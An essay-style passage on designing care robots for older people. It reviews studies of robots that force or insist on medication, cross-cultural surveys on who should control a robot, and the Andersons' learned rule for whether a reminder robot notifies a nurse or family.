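How often people mentioned a value is a poor guide to what they would put first. They mentioned competence most often, and a designer who ranked values by counting mentions would have put autonomy near the bottom, even though everyone gave the resident the last word. Zhong and Schmiedel explain that autonomy mattered mainly when someone refused, whereas safety was relevant throughout the walk.

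Five residents of one home can't represent Swiss residents in general, let alone anyone else. A member of the care staff also accompanied the three residents in their focus group. They may have welcomed the company, but it made it difficult to complain about being pushed to attend therapy.

### Experiments on forcing and insisting

*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, combined interviews with experiments to learn how people judge a robot that overrides a refusal. An anthropologist first interviewed 30 residents, aged 80 on average, in nine care homes in southern Finland and read them a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force.

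Most residents reacted with aversion or fear, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When asked about a human nurse doing the same thing, they disagreed. Some thought it would be worse, since a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because the patient could at least ask her for an explanation. A few residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything. Designers have reason to be cautious about this response, because people who have already lost a lot of control may ask for less of it.

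The four experiments used similar stories. A doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure that a patient takes some medicine. The patient refuses, and the nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten seven-point scales. The paper reports 2,150 participants in total, although the samples in its main analyses add up to about 1,880.

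The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The last column shows how much the effect of forcing depended on whether the nurse was a robot.

| Setting | People analysed | What else varied | Forcing or respecting | Forcing combined with type of nurse |
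|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo, Finland | 135 | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Library in Helsinki, Finland | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 0.17 | 0.06 |

People generally preferred the nurse who respected the refusal, and they judged a robot more harshly than a human for using force. In the first three experiments, the difference was 0.56 to 0.97 points on the seven-point scale. It appeared whether or not the nurse was competent, and whether the patient lived or died. When the nurse respected the refusal, people usually rated the robot about as highly as the human.

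In one exception, people rated an incompetent human nurse slightly higher for obeying the doctor than for respecting the patient's refusal. Their support for the patient therefore depended partly on whether they trusted the nurse's judgement, which is relevant to a robot that often misunderstands speech.

These experiments establish an outer limit for care robots more than they help with ordinary reminders. Nobody is proposing that a bedside robot hold a woman down, and the medicine in the story was not absolutely necessary. Participants' average age ranged from 29 to 42 across the experiments. Laakasuo and colleagues describe their results as coming from two cultures, but they recruited the online participants through a survey site that required good English, which doesn't establish what country someone is from.

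Arriaga (2023) and four co-authors tested a milder kind of pressure. They worked in Portugal, but 316 of their 524 participants were Brazilian and 179 were Portuguese. In their story, a human or robot nurse visits a patient with no cognitive problems who refuses an unpleasant medicine. The nurse explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the patient's decision or says the patient will have to take it.

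| Rating of Lena, from 1 to 7 | Respects the refusal | Insists | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Lena seemed much warmer when she respected the refusal than when she insisted, but slightly less competent and trustworthy. The difference in trust appeared only when she had talked about the benefits of the medicine. People found her conduct equally acceptable whether she was a robot or a human, perhaps because she only insisted and didn't use force.

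The choice of question could therefore determine which robot a company builds. A company that tests two versions and keeps the more trusted one may choose the robot that insists, even though people find insisting less acceptable. The company should decide what it wants to measure before it sees the scores. It should also ask people who receive care, since only 11.5% of Arriaga's participants said they had ever needed such assistance themselves.

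The Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies public views on robots, ran online polls on whether a care robot's behaviour should depend on who owns it. The results are only suggestive, because respondents chose to take part and may be younger and keener on technology than most residents. One person can also answer several polls, so there may be more responses than people. The question is still worth asking residents, because many of them will live with a robot that somebody else owns.

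### Turning answers into a requirement

A requirement is a statement that an engineer can build from and a tester can check. "The robot respects autonomy" is too vague, because the makers of almost any robot could claim to meet it. To write a better one, the designer should record who wants the robot to do what and under what circumstances, then separate what people agree on from what they dispute.

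In the Swiss home, people agreed that the resident could refuse therapy. They disagreed about how much the robot should encourage her first, and about what it should tell staff. One possible requirement would be:

*When a resident refuses a therapy session, the robot gives her one reason to go and asks once more. If she refuses again, it accepts her decision and doesn't mention that session again. It tells her that the therapist will see that she isn't coming, and it passes on her reason only if she agrees.*

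A tester can refuse twice, count the robot's replies and look at the therapist's screen. The single extra request is a compromise between the staff's habit of trying at least twice and the residents' lack of interest in being motivated. The interviews don't prove that one is the right number, so the designer should record it as a judgement and let residents set it to zero. The designer should then act out the refusal with residents and staff, because a rule that sounds reasonable may irritate people when a robot follows it in practice.

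Sometimes a technical change removes part of the conflict. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who asked caregivers and medical staff about a robot that uses a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming when the older person asked. The caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job. The engineers responded with software that analyses the movement of the joints and doesn't store the camera images. This protects the older person's dignity better, but it doesn't settle whether she can turn the system off.

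Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups often assumed that the older person had accepted certain rules when the robot arrived, and they expected her to keep to them. One older participant added the condition that nobody had forced Marie to choose between the robot and a care home. Draper and Sorell therefore recommend an individual agreement that includes a trial period and normally lets the older person veto sharing data with particular people. If she repeatedly ignores the agreement, they recommend that someone talk to her about changing it or removing the robot.

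### When residents and relatives give different answers

Suppose 20 relatives and eight residents answer a question about missed-dose alerts. Eighteen relatives want the alerts, but six residents don't. In the combined count, 20 of the 28 people want them, mainly because relatives were easier to reach and so outnumber residents in the survey. The designer should report the two groups separately and never use the combined total to settle a question about residents' privacy.

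The next step is to find out what each group wants the alerts for. A daughter may only want to know that her mother is up and about by ten, while her mother may object only to the robot sending a list of her tablets. A message saying "Up and about" could satisfy both. If the daughter does want the list, the mother should decide whether to share it, provided the mother has capacity, because it is about her body and treatment.

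Relatives should decide some other matters. A resident's daughter, for example, can choose how many messages she receives and whether she can be called at night. In the Swiss study, all the relatives disliked the idea of giving the robot access to information about the resident's family. One feared that talk about relatives could cause offence. A resident's consent to personal conversation doesn't permit the care home or the maker to enter her son's divorce into the robot's records.

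A defender of family determination could object that separate interviews already treat the family as a set of individuals, when its real opinion is the one it reaches by talking together. Designers can partly meet this objection by also holding a family conversation after speaking to the resident alone. If she says in private that she wants her children to decide, designers should accept that, but if she says she doesn't, a later family consensus shouldn't override her.

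The majority view among residents should only influence the default setting. If six of eight residents reject the alerts, the robot should arrive with them turned off, and the other two should be able to turn them on.

### When a relative is in the room

A relative can make an interview easier because she may know that the resident hears better on the left or gets confused by long questions. But a relative may also answer for the resident, as the son of the 88-year-old Hyodol user did when visitors came to install the doll. Even a relative who says nothing can make it hard for a resident to admit that she doesn't want that relative to call her about missed tablets.

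The simplest solution is to include time alone with the resident in every interview and to tell everyone about it when making the appointment. That way the resident doesn't have to ask her daughter to leave, and the daughter has no reason to feel accused. The interviewer can ask the daughter for her own views separately. A resident who finds talking tiring can point to cards, as people did in the Swiss study, but the cards should show things the robot might do as well as values.

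If the daughter stays, the interviewer should put each question to the mother first and write down who answered. If the mother says "Whatever my daughter thinks," the interviewer should follow up with a question such as "And if she left it up to you?" Answers about alerts, cameras and passwords should be provisional until the interviewer can ask the mother again in private. Until then, the robot should use the setting that shares the least information, except when calling for help in an emergency, because the mother can share more later.

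A resident may give one answer in front of her family and another when she is alone. With her daughter beside her, a woman might say that the robot's alerts are a lovely idea, then say two days later, alone, that she can't stand them. The interviewer should remind her of both answers and ask which one the robot should follow. The private answer isn't necessarily the true one, since she may have quarrelled with her daughter that morning. If she chooses to turn the alerts off, the interviewer should also ask whether she wants to tell her daughter herself, and shouldn't tell the daughter without her permission.

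## Checking how far national culture predicts what people want

Asking each resident what they want is slow, so a company that sells a care robot in a dozen countries may instead choose its settings from published scores that rank countries from individualist to collectivist. The robot might then send alerts to a resident's daughter in Seoul but keep the same information private in Seattle. Whether this works depends on what the scores measure and how much people within a country differ.

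### What the scores measure

The best-known national scores for individualism come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) describes his method. In the 1970s he surveyed employees of one multinational company in 39 countries. He compared how much they valued personal time and choice at work with how much they valued job security and training, and gave each country a single score for individualism. He treated collectivism as a low score on the same scale. A high score therefore means that the company's employees in that country cared a lot about personal time and choice at work fifty years ago, but it doesn't show who they thought should decide about their parents' care.

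Hofstede warned that his scores could not explain how individuals behave. For example, the scores correlate with a country's latitude, but moving from the south of Japan to the north doesn't make someone more individualist. He also expected the scores to change, and Japanese workers had already moved towards individualism between his first and second rounds of data.

Most researchers now measure individuals instead, by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. Oyserman and colleagues found 27 scales of this kind and sorted their contents. A sense of duty to the group appeared in 85% of the collectivism scales, harmony in 57% and respect for hierarchy in only 17%. Personal independence appeared in 83% of the individualism scales and privacy in 22%.

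These statements are poorly suited to decisions about care. A typical item on harmony is "I make an effort to avoid disagreements with my group members." The courtier who echoed the Duke of Qi would score high on this item, while Yan Ying, who disagreed with the duke, would score low. A typical item on advice is "Before making a decision, I always consult with others." A resident could agree strongly with that and still expect to make the final decision about her tablets.

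People also choose their answers by comparing themselves with those around them. Oyserman and colleagues cite work suggesting that even slight individualism stands out in China, so a Chinese respondent may rate it more extremely than an American would. The same answer can therefore reflect different attitudes in the two countries.

### How much two countries overlap

Even if a scale measured how much say people want their families to have, scores within each country would vary widely around the average.

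Researchers usually express the gap between two countries' average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary within a country. Suppose scores in both countries follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If we pick one person at random from each country and subtract the score of the person from the less collectivist country from the other's, the difference averages *d* over many pairs, with a standard deviation of √2. The person from the more collectivist country therefore has the higher score with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point.

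If *d* is 0.3, this comes to Φ(0.21), or about 58%. If *d* is 0.5, it is about 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A designer can also work out how often a national default would suit people. Suppose that everyone above the midpoint between the two countries' average collectivism scores wants the robot to alert their family about missed doses, and everyone below it doesn't. The company turns alerts on in the more collectivist country and off in the other. Even with a perfect scale, the default would suit only 56% of people in each country if the averages were 0.3 standard deviations apart, and 60% if they were 0.5 apart, so at least 40% of residents would get the wrong setting.

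### The United States and East Asia

Oyserman and colleagues combined 50 international studies, published since 1980, that compared Americans or Canadians with people elsewhere. The table gives the average gaps they found for seven places, in standard deviations. The last column shows the result of the overlap calculation for the gap in collectivism.

| Place | How much more individualist Americans were | How much more collectivist people there were | Chance that a random person there is more collectivist than a random American |
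|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 | −0.06 | 48% |
| Germany | 0.01 | −0.07 | 48% |
| South Korea | 0.39 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | 0.18 | 55% |
| India | 0.29 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Mainland China | 0.46 | 0.66 | 68% |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | 1.06 | 77% |

The Japanese and Korean results are the most surprising. Americans were slightly more collectivist than the Japanese, and the small difference between Americans and Koreans was not statistically significant. Only the gap with Taiwan is large enough to make guessing from nationality fairly reliable, and it is based on three studies with considerably different results. Japan is closer to Germany on collectivism than to Taiwan, so the table does not support the idea of a single East Asian culture.

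The results depended heavily on which statements the researchers used to measure individualism. Americans scored 0.49 standard deviations above the Japanese when the scales included being unique, but 0.66 below them when the scales left it out. Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, argued that such swings cast doubt on whether individualism and collectivism are valid constructs. Privacy matters most for a monitoring robot. The gap with Japan on privacy was large, at 0.82, but that figure came from two studies that used the same scale.

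More than 80% of the studies sampled undergraduates. Even people surveyed as students in 1985 are now only about 60, younger than most care home residents. The gap in individualism between Americans and Japanese was somewhat larger among other adults (0.44) than among students (0.23), but only two studies included such adults, and the difference could be due to chance. The figures may therefore understate how much older people differ across countries.

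Two Japanese psychologists, Takano and Osaka, had reached a similar conclusion about their own country in *An Unsupported Common View*, which reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan with the United States. Fourteen did not support the belief that the Japanese are more collectivist, and the remaining one had little to do with the ordinary meaning of collectivism. A second review, in 2018, had much the same result. In *The "common view" and the "cultural binary"*, Vignoles agreed that evidence for the belief was still missing and observed that researchers keep repeating it.

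Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, called the second review's conclusion misguided and criticised its method. Takano and Osaka (2018) replied that all four published commentaries shared their basic judgement that the common view is untenable, which is hard to reconcile with the word "misguided". Counting studies for and against is a crude method, because a small study counts as much as a large one. The meta-analysis avoids that problem and found a modest difference in individualism, so we can't conclude that the two countries are identical. Neither approach found the wide gap in collectivism that a designer would need to justify giving a Japanese daughter more authority than an American one.

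A Japanese design team can't rely on its own intuition either. According to *Japanese Collectivism*, a book chapter on the same dispute, most people in Japan firmly believe that the Japanese are collectivists.

### Who should decide about a robot in Japan, Ireland and Finland

General scales of collectivism were not designed for care robots, so surveys about the robots themselves should be more useful. Most of these surveys measure acceptance, meaning whether people would like to have a robot. In *Exploring Perceptions toward Home-Care Robots for Older People*, Suwa, Tsujimura and colleagues (2020) also asked who should decide whether to use one. Between November 2018 and February 2019, they collected 1,004 questionnaires from older people, family carers and care professionals in one Japanese prefecture, across Ireland and in parts of Finland. The table shows how many agreed, at least to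 some extent, with four statements about who should decide.

| Statement | Japan | Ireland | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user should decide | About 90% | 96.9% | About 90% |
| If the user can't decide, relatives who know the user well should | 93.7% | 76.4% | 83.1% |
| A health professional should assess and decide | 44.6% | 74% | 61% |
| The decision should depend on how useful the robot is to the family | 66.9% | About 80% | About 80% |

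On the first statement, Japan's answers were similar to those of the two European countries. On the last, Japanese respondents were the least inclined to treat the family's benefit as decisive, though a collectivism ranking would lead a designer to expect the opposite. They did favour relatives more strongly once the user could no longer decide. Suwa and colleagues see that as a sign that self-determination is not yet well established in Japan, and link it to families' legal duty there to supervise relatives who can't make decisions. But the question covered only people who have lost the ability to decide, so the answers are weak evidence about people who can still decide.

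The answers also overlap, which limits what a designer can learn from them. In Ireland, 96.9% agreed that the user should decide and 74% agreed that a professional should, so at least seven in ten must have agreed with both. They may have meant that the nurse advises and the user chooses, or they may not have considered that the two could disagree. To learn more, the researchers would have had to describe a user who wants the robot and a nurse who doesn't.

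The mix of respondents also differed between the countries. Care professionals made up 60% of the Japanese sample but only 37% of the Finnish one, while older people made up 33% in Japan and 59% in Finland. (Some people belonged to more than one group.) Suwa and colleagues did not report results for the three groups separately, so any difference between Japan and Finland may partly reflect a difference between people who give care and people who receive it. The low Japanese support for decisions by professionals is more surprising because most of the Japanese respondents were care professionals themselves.

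The survey also covered which functions people wanted. Telling relatives and support staff about an unexpected change in the older person was among the five most popular in all three countries. Checking that the older person had taken their medication was in the top five in Japan and Finland but not in Ireland, so the countries didn't divide into East and West on this function. The survey had no question about whether respondents would still want these functions if the older person objected.

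Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a model to explain users' ethical perceptions*, analysed the same survey's questions on personal data and on taking part in research. They tested whether people in the three countries group these questions in the same way, and arrived at a model with four clusters: letting the robot collect images, letting health professionals use information such as vital signs and location, letting professionals and researchers reuse processed data, and joining research. The model fitted the Finnish answers fairly well and the Irish ones poorly. The analysis covers privacy and doesn't show who wins a disagreement. Willingness to be filmed and willingness to let a nurse see one's location are separate attitudes, so a setup screen should ask for each permission on its own.

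Suwa and colleagues found the Irish more willing than the Finns to use a care robot, but Ide and colleagues found the opposite. The later analysis left out 118 incomplete Irish questionnaires and counted people with two roles twice, which may explain the difference. A ranking that depends on such choices is too unreliable to justify different robots for Ireland and Finland.

A newer study of the same three countries, *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots* (2024), deals only with acceptance. The Kyung Hee survey also deals only with acceptance, and it covered only South Korea. The Swiss interviews about refused therapy did cover authority, but only in one nursing home.

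### Does a collectivist person judge care robots differently?

A resident's own collectivism score might predict what she wants even if her country's average does not. If so, a robot could give her a short questionnaire when it arrives and choose its settings from the result.

*Attitudes of Israelis toward family caregivers assisted by a robot* (AboJabel and Ayalon, 2023) tested how well such scores predict opinions. In an online experiment, 618 Jewish Israelis, with an average age of about 52, read about Dahlia, a 70-year-old widow with diabetes and high blood pressure who lives alone. In one version, her three children look after her with the help of a robot that does housework, entertains her, reminds her to take her medication and lets her talk to people remotely. In the other, they share the care among themselves.

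Participants disapproved much more of the children with a robot, giving them an average of 3.49 on a five-point scale of disapproval, compared with 2.46 for the children without one. They also expected Dahlia to be worse off with the robot (2.71 versus 1.96).

Participants' own values explained far less. AboJabel and Ayalon measured four orientations. The closest to accepting a family's authority was vertical collectivism, which combines belonging to a group with accepting inequality inside it. People who scored higher on it disapproved more of the children who used a robot, but together with religiosity it accounted for only 3% of the variation in their ratings. Across the study's four outcomes, the combinations of values and background facts they tested explained between 2% and 12% of the variation. Age predicted the expected effect on Dahlia better than any value score, with older participants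 less worried about the robot.

The scales were not very reliable, which tends to hide real connections, so these figures may somewhat understate how much values matter. Participants averaged 4.01 out of 5 on one form of individualism and 3.99 on one form of collectivism, and a single ranking from individualist to collectivist cannot represent people who are both.

Participants judged whether Dahlia's children were doing their duty. They weren't asked who should control the robot, and the story left out whether Dahlia had wanted it. A son in a community that disapproves of care robots might hesitate to buy one, but his hesitation wouldn't show whether he or his mother should control it.

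### Controlling an AI and feeling connected to it

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found larger differences between groups. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people online. Each participant read about one imaginary AI system, such as one that manages a home, monitors well-being or protects wildlife. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected to it.

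European Americans rated control 4.21 on average, and Chinese participants rated it 3.72. For connection, the averages were 2.61 and 3.81. The gap is about 0.5 standard deviations for control and more than 1 for connection. If the answers were normally distributed and we paired European Americans with Chinese participants at random, the European American would care more about control in about 65% of pairs, and the Chinese participant would care more about connection in about 79%.

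These results don't show that older Chinese people want less say over their robots. The Chinese participants were 32 years old on average, and the systems in the study included wildlife and factory systems as well as ones for the home. Even so, these participants rated control well above the middle of the scale. The question was also about people's control over a machine, and a mother and daughter who disagree about missed-dose alerts may both want plenty of that.

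On a question closer to everyday life with a robot, 52% of Chinese participants preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with 20% of European Americans. The groups differ widely, but a designer would still have almost no idea what any particular Chinese user would choose.

African Americans cared about control nearly as much as European Americans did, but more about connection, where they averaged 3.13. A robot with a single setting for all Americans would not reflect that difference. The groups differed most on connection, which is mainly a question of manners, such as how warmly a robot talks and how often it starts a conversation. The findings are therefore more useful for setting a robot's manners than for deciding who may overrule whom.

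People in different countries can also judge a robot's conduct similarly where cultural stereotypes suggest they would differ. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Takanori Komatsu, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz gave Japanese and American participants a dilemma in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Patterns of blame were similar in the two countries, and participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act. The experiment examined blame in a rare emergency rather than authority over a bedside robot, so it neither supports nor rules out national differences in views on who should control one.

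### Does Japan love robots?

Journalists and engineers often say that the Japanese love robots, and some trace this to the belief that spirits live in objects. If the Japanese did love robots, a robot maker might expect Japanese residents to put up with more reminders and monitoring.

The survey by Suwa and colleagues gives the claim some support. About 61% of the Japanese respondents knew robots from the news, cartoons and other media, and a quarter had used a robot pet, a humanoid or a robot cleaner. Between 70% and 72% would use a care robot for a relative or for themselves, compared with 53% in Finland. But in Ireland, which has no comparable reputation, the figure was 67% to 69%. Only 9.3% of the Japanese respondents had used a care robot. In every country, at least a fifth of respondents felt uncomfortable about using one. Talking robots are also rare in Japan's care homes, according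 to the health ministry's figures.

Suwa and colleagues also cite a 2017 European Union survey in which 26% of people were comfortable with the idea of a robot providing services and companionship when they were old or infirm. The figure was 45% in Poland and 11% in Portugal, a much wider gap than the roughly three points that Suwa and colleagues found between Japan and Ireland. In Ireland it was 26%, about 40 points below the two-thirds who were willing to use a care robot in Suwa's survey only a year or two later. Irish attitudes can hardly have changed that fast, so the choice of question and respondents made far more difference than the choice between Japan and Ireland. The European survey sampled the general public, while Suwa and colleagues approached people already involved with ageing or care, showed them pictures and defined a care robot broadly enough to include monitoring devices.

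The Japanese respondents were therefore more familiar with robots than the others were, and more positive about them than the Finns. It is an exaggeration to say that they love robots, and a resident who likes robots may still object to one that reports on her behaviour to her daughter.

### Using group figures without guessing about a resident

Group figures help a company decide what to build and what to ask. People in all three countries wanted relatives to hear about unexpected changes, so an alert function is worth developing for each country. Support for having relatives decide when a user can't was strong in Japan, which is a good reason to ask users there, during setup, whom they would trust to speak for them. Three-quarters of respondents in Ireland agreed, so the question is worth asking there too. A robot can also use survey data for its first guess about small matters such as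 greetings and topics of conversation, if the user can easily correct it.

Survey findings can also expose a bad reason for a design. About 90% of Japanese respondents would leave the choice of a robot to the user, so a company that plans to give relatives control in its Japanese version because "families decide there" should reconsider. It should then ask Japanese residents about alerts and refusals, since Suwa and colleagues did not ask respondents to weigh these against the resident's wishes.

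It is better for a care robot to start with family alerts switched off, even in a country where a clear majority wants them on, because a resident can share more later but can't take back what the robot has already shared. Suppose that 60 of every 100 residents want their daughters to hear about missed doses. If the alerts start switched on, the other 40 lose privacy they wanted to keep. If the alerts start switched off, the 60 have to say yes once.

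Only the resident can say whether her daughter should be told about tonight's tablet, which of her children she trusts, and whether she would rather let one of them decide. If she can no longer answer, her earlier instructions and the people who know her well are better guides than her nationality. Two women in Osaka have the same country score even if one has lunch with her daughter every Sunday and the other hasn't spoken to hers in ten years.

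## Writing a decision rule for refusals and family disagreement

After a resident has said what she wants, somebody has to turn her answers into instructions a computer can follow. The robot also needs instructions for situations nobody asked her about, such as the first time she refuses a new drug. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues observe in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that programmers often set the robot's priorities themselves, sometimes just by the order in which they list its possible plans in a file. They think a care robot should be able to report its reasons, for example when it puts a user's health before her free will. Researchers have tried several ways of writing rules that a robot could report and other people could check.

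### The Andersons' medication reminder

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed a rule for a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or say nothing. They give the robot duties to minimise harm, maximise benefit and respect the patient's autonomy in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. Each duty holds unless another outweighs it, an idea they take from the philosopher W. D. Ross.

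An ethicist scores both actions on every duty. A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, a negative score means it violates the duty, and zero means the duty isn't involved. Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to 1, and those for benefit from −2 to 2.

Suppose the patient will come to harm without the medicine. Each action gets a score for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. Notifying the overseer scores (1, 0, −1) because it helps prevent the harm but goes against the patient's wishes. Saying nothing scores (−1, 0, 1). The robot subtracts the second set of scores from the first and gets (2, 0, −2), so notifying is two points better on harm and two points worse on autonomy.

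The Andersons don't set the duties' relative importance by hand. They wrote a program, GenEth, that infers a rule from cases ethicists have already decided. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* goes through the process for the medication reminder. The program starts with no duties and a rule that approves every action, and an ethicist then enters cases:

- **The patient will be harmed without the medicine.** The ethicist prefers to notify and gives harm as the reason, so the program adds a duty to minimise harm.
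- **The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable.** The ethicist prefers silence. Notifying is better on benefit, so the program asks what counts in favour of silence, and the ethicist enters respect for autonomy.
- **The medicine would end debilitating symptoms.** The ethicist prefers to notify. The scores are the same as for the slightly more comfortable patient, but the answer is the opposite, so the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the benefit scale from one point either way to two.

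The program raises the minimum differences in its rule until the rule excludes every wrong answer but still covers every right one. The resulting rule favours notifying the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the harm difference is at least 1
- the benefit difference is at least 3
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference is at least −3 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

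| Case | Harm, benefit, autonomy | Condition met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the medicine | (2, 0, −2) | Harm at least 1 | Notify |
| Small benefit from the medicine | (0, 2, −2) | None | Don't notify |
| Large benefit from the medicine | (0, 4, −2) | Benefit at least 3 | Notify |

The long condition makes more sense when the robot reverses the comparison to check whether silence is better. In the small-benefit case, the reversed differences are (0, −2, 2), which meet all three parts of the condition, so the robot stays silent.

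One advantage of this method is that people can check it. If a resident asks why the robot called a nurse, staff can find the condition that applied and the cases it came from. The Andersons ran a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot. They also describe an imaginary case, involving no relatives, in which a robot in an assisted living facility lets a man postpone his medicine because he is busy talking. When he ignores a later reminder and a doctor has warned that he will soon be in a lot of pain, the robot tells a nurse.

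### Scoring the blood-pressure tablet

To apply the rule to the woman who refuses her blood-pressure tablet, an ethicist has to decide whether a missed dose is a harm or a lost benefit. If the ethicist scores it as a harm because it might contribute to a stroke, the differences are (2, 0, −2) and the robot tells the nurse. If the ethicist scores it as the loss of a small benefit to her long-term health, the differences are (0, 2, −2) and the robot tells no one. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the result depends on which one the ethicist chooses.

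Once the harm difference is 2, her reasons for refusing can't change the result. They mattered more in an earlier rule from the same project, which Hooker and Kim (2018) quote in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. Under that rule, health workers should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision wasn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to do good. The rule for notifying has no condition about autonomy. That may be acceptable when the overseer is a nurse, who can talk to the patient and then respect her answer, but it is harder to defend when the overseer is the patient's daughter.

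The rule can also approve both actions. In the Andersons' cases, the scores for notifying and silence mirror each other, so every difference is even. But suppose silence scores −1 on harm and notifying scores 0, because the only nurse on duty is unlikely to come in time. With the same autonomy scores as before, the differences are (1, 0, −2), which meet the harm condition. The reversed differences, (−1, 0, 2), meet the long condition, so silence passes too. The Andersons let a robot choose any of the actions its rule ranks equally highest, so this patient's privacy could depend on an arbitrary choice.

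A designer can find such ties before the robot enters anyone's home. These scales allow only 225 combinations of differences, and a computer can check them all in a moment. People should then decide what the robot does in each tie.

### Adding a duty to keep family agreement

None of these duties concerns the family. In slides from a talk, Anderson and Anderson (2017) list seven duties for a more capable eldercare robot, including keeping its commitments, preventing immobility and staying ready for work, which requires charging its battery. None of the seven concerns the patient's relatives either. The slides do distinguish degrees of intrusion. In one situation, warning the patient scores −1 on autonomy and notifying somebody else scores −2.

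Suppose a designer adds a duty to keep family agreement, scored from −1 to 1. The Andersons propose no such duty, and the scores are only an illustration. The overseer is now the daughter, who has asked to hear about missed doses, so the designer scores telling her as 1 and staying silent as −1, a difference of 2. With that difference as the last number, the small-benefit case becomes (0, 2, −2, 2). The designer also adds a condition to the rule that the robot should notify her if the difference in family agreement is at least 2.

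The robot now has a reason to tell the daughter, although the tablet and her mother's refusal are the same as before. To avoid a tie, the designer must also add "family difference at least −1" to the long condition. The reversed differences, (0, −2, 2, −2), then fail this condition, and the answer changes from silence to notification.

GenEth could learn a duty like this from ethicists. In *GENETH*, the Andersons enter another case, in which the patient won't respond to the robot at all. The ethicist wants the robot to notify the overseer, but the scores match those of the small-benefit case, where the robot was right not to notify, so the ethicist resolves the contradiction by adding a duty to maximise interaction. Ethicists who believed that a daughter should hear about her mother's refusals would run into a similar contradiction and could add a duty of family agreement. If they thought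 the refusals were none of her business, they would have no reason to enter the case, and the program would never prompt them to add that duty. The method can therefore produce different rules for different cultures, depending on the ethicists and the duties they list.

The scores can also carry cultural assumptions, because a single number for family agreement doesn't show which idea of harmony it is based on. A score of 1 for telling the daughter assumes that keeping her informed keeps the family in agreement. Someone who thinks of harmony as Yan Ying did, with room for open disagreement, might say that going behind the mother's back damages it. If telling the daughter scores −1 and silence scores 1, the differences are (0, 2, −2, −2) and the robot stays silent.

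The new condition also needs a limit. If the daughter bullies her mother about her health, telling the daughter may do harm, and the differences might be (−2, 0, −2, 2). The family condition still favours telling the daughter, but the harm condition favours silence, so the rule produces another tie. Requiring a harm difference of at least −1 within the family condition would prevent this.

The published rule compares only notifying and not notifying, which leaves out what may be a better action: offering to help the mother phone her daughter. The Andersons hoped to extend the rule to more actions and to account for whether an action can wait. That extension would matter here, because telling the daughter can wait until tomorrow.

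### When ethicists disagree

The Andersons respond to moral disagreement by restricting what robots decide. If ethicists can't reach a consensus about some area of life, they think it would be "unwise to permit such systems to function within it". But they expect consensus to be common. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This is plausible when a robot forces medicine on people, which most participants in the Finnish experiments disliked. It is less convincing for a missed-dose alert, because the robot only carries the message and the disagreement is about what a mother owes her daughter.

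Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the rules learned by their program, *GenEth*, on 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists gave their own answers, which matched the program's in 123 of 140 responses, or 88%. But the program had learned from 60% of the dilemmas, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 responses, or about 85%. Anderson and Anderson don't report what ethical traditions the five came from, so their agreement is weak evidence of agreement across cultures.

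The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Anderson and Anderson think a machine is unlikely to be chosen for this task because the subject is so sensitive. But a robot that repeats a reminder after a patient refuses is already trying to change the patient's mind.

If Sorell, Draper and Fan formed the panel, they would probably disagree about whether the robot should tell the daughter that her mother refused the tablet. Under the Andersons' standard, the robot should not make a decision on which the panel disagrees. Hooker and Kim object that "not making a choice is itself a choice". A robot that said nothing would be keeping the mother's secret, so a person would still have to decide beforehand who hears about her refusals.

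A company might instead recruit one panel in Leeds and another in Hangzhou. The members of each panel might agree with one another, but only because the company chose them, and a Confucian in Leeds or a liberal in Hangzhou would still get a robot that follows values they don't share. The Andersons' method would be more useful for showing whether people disagree because they list different duties, score the same action differently or give the duties different weight.

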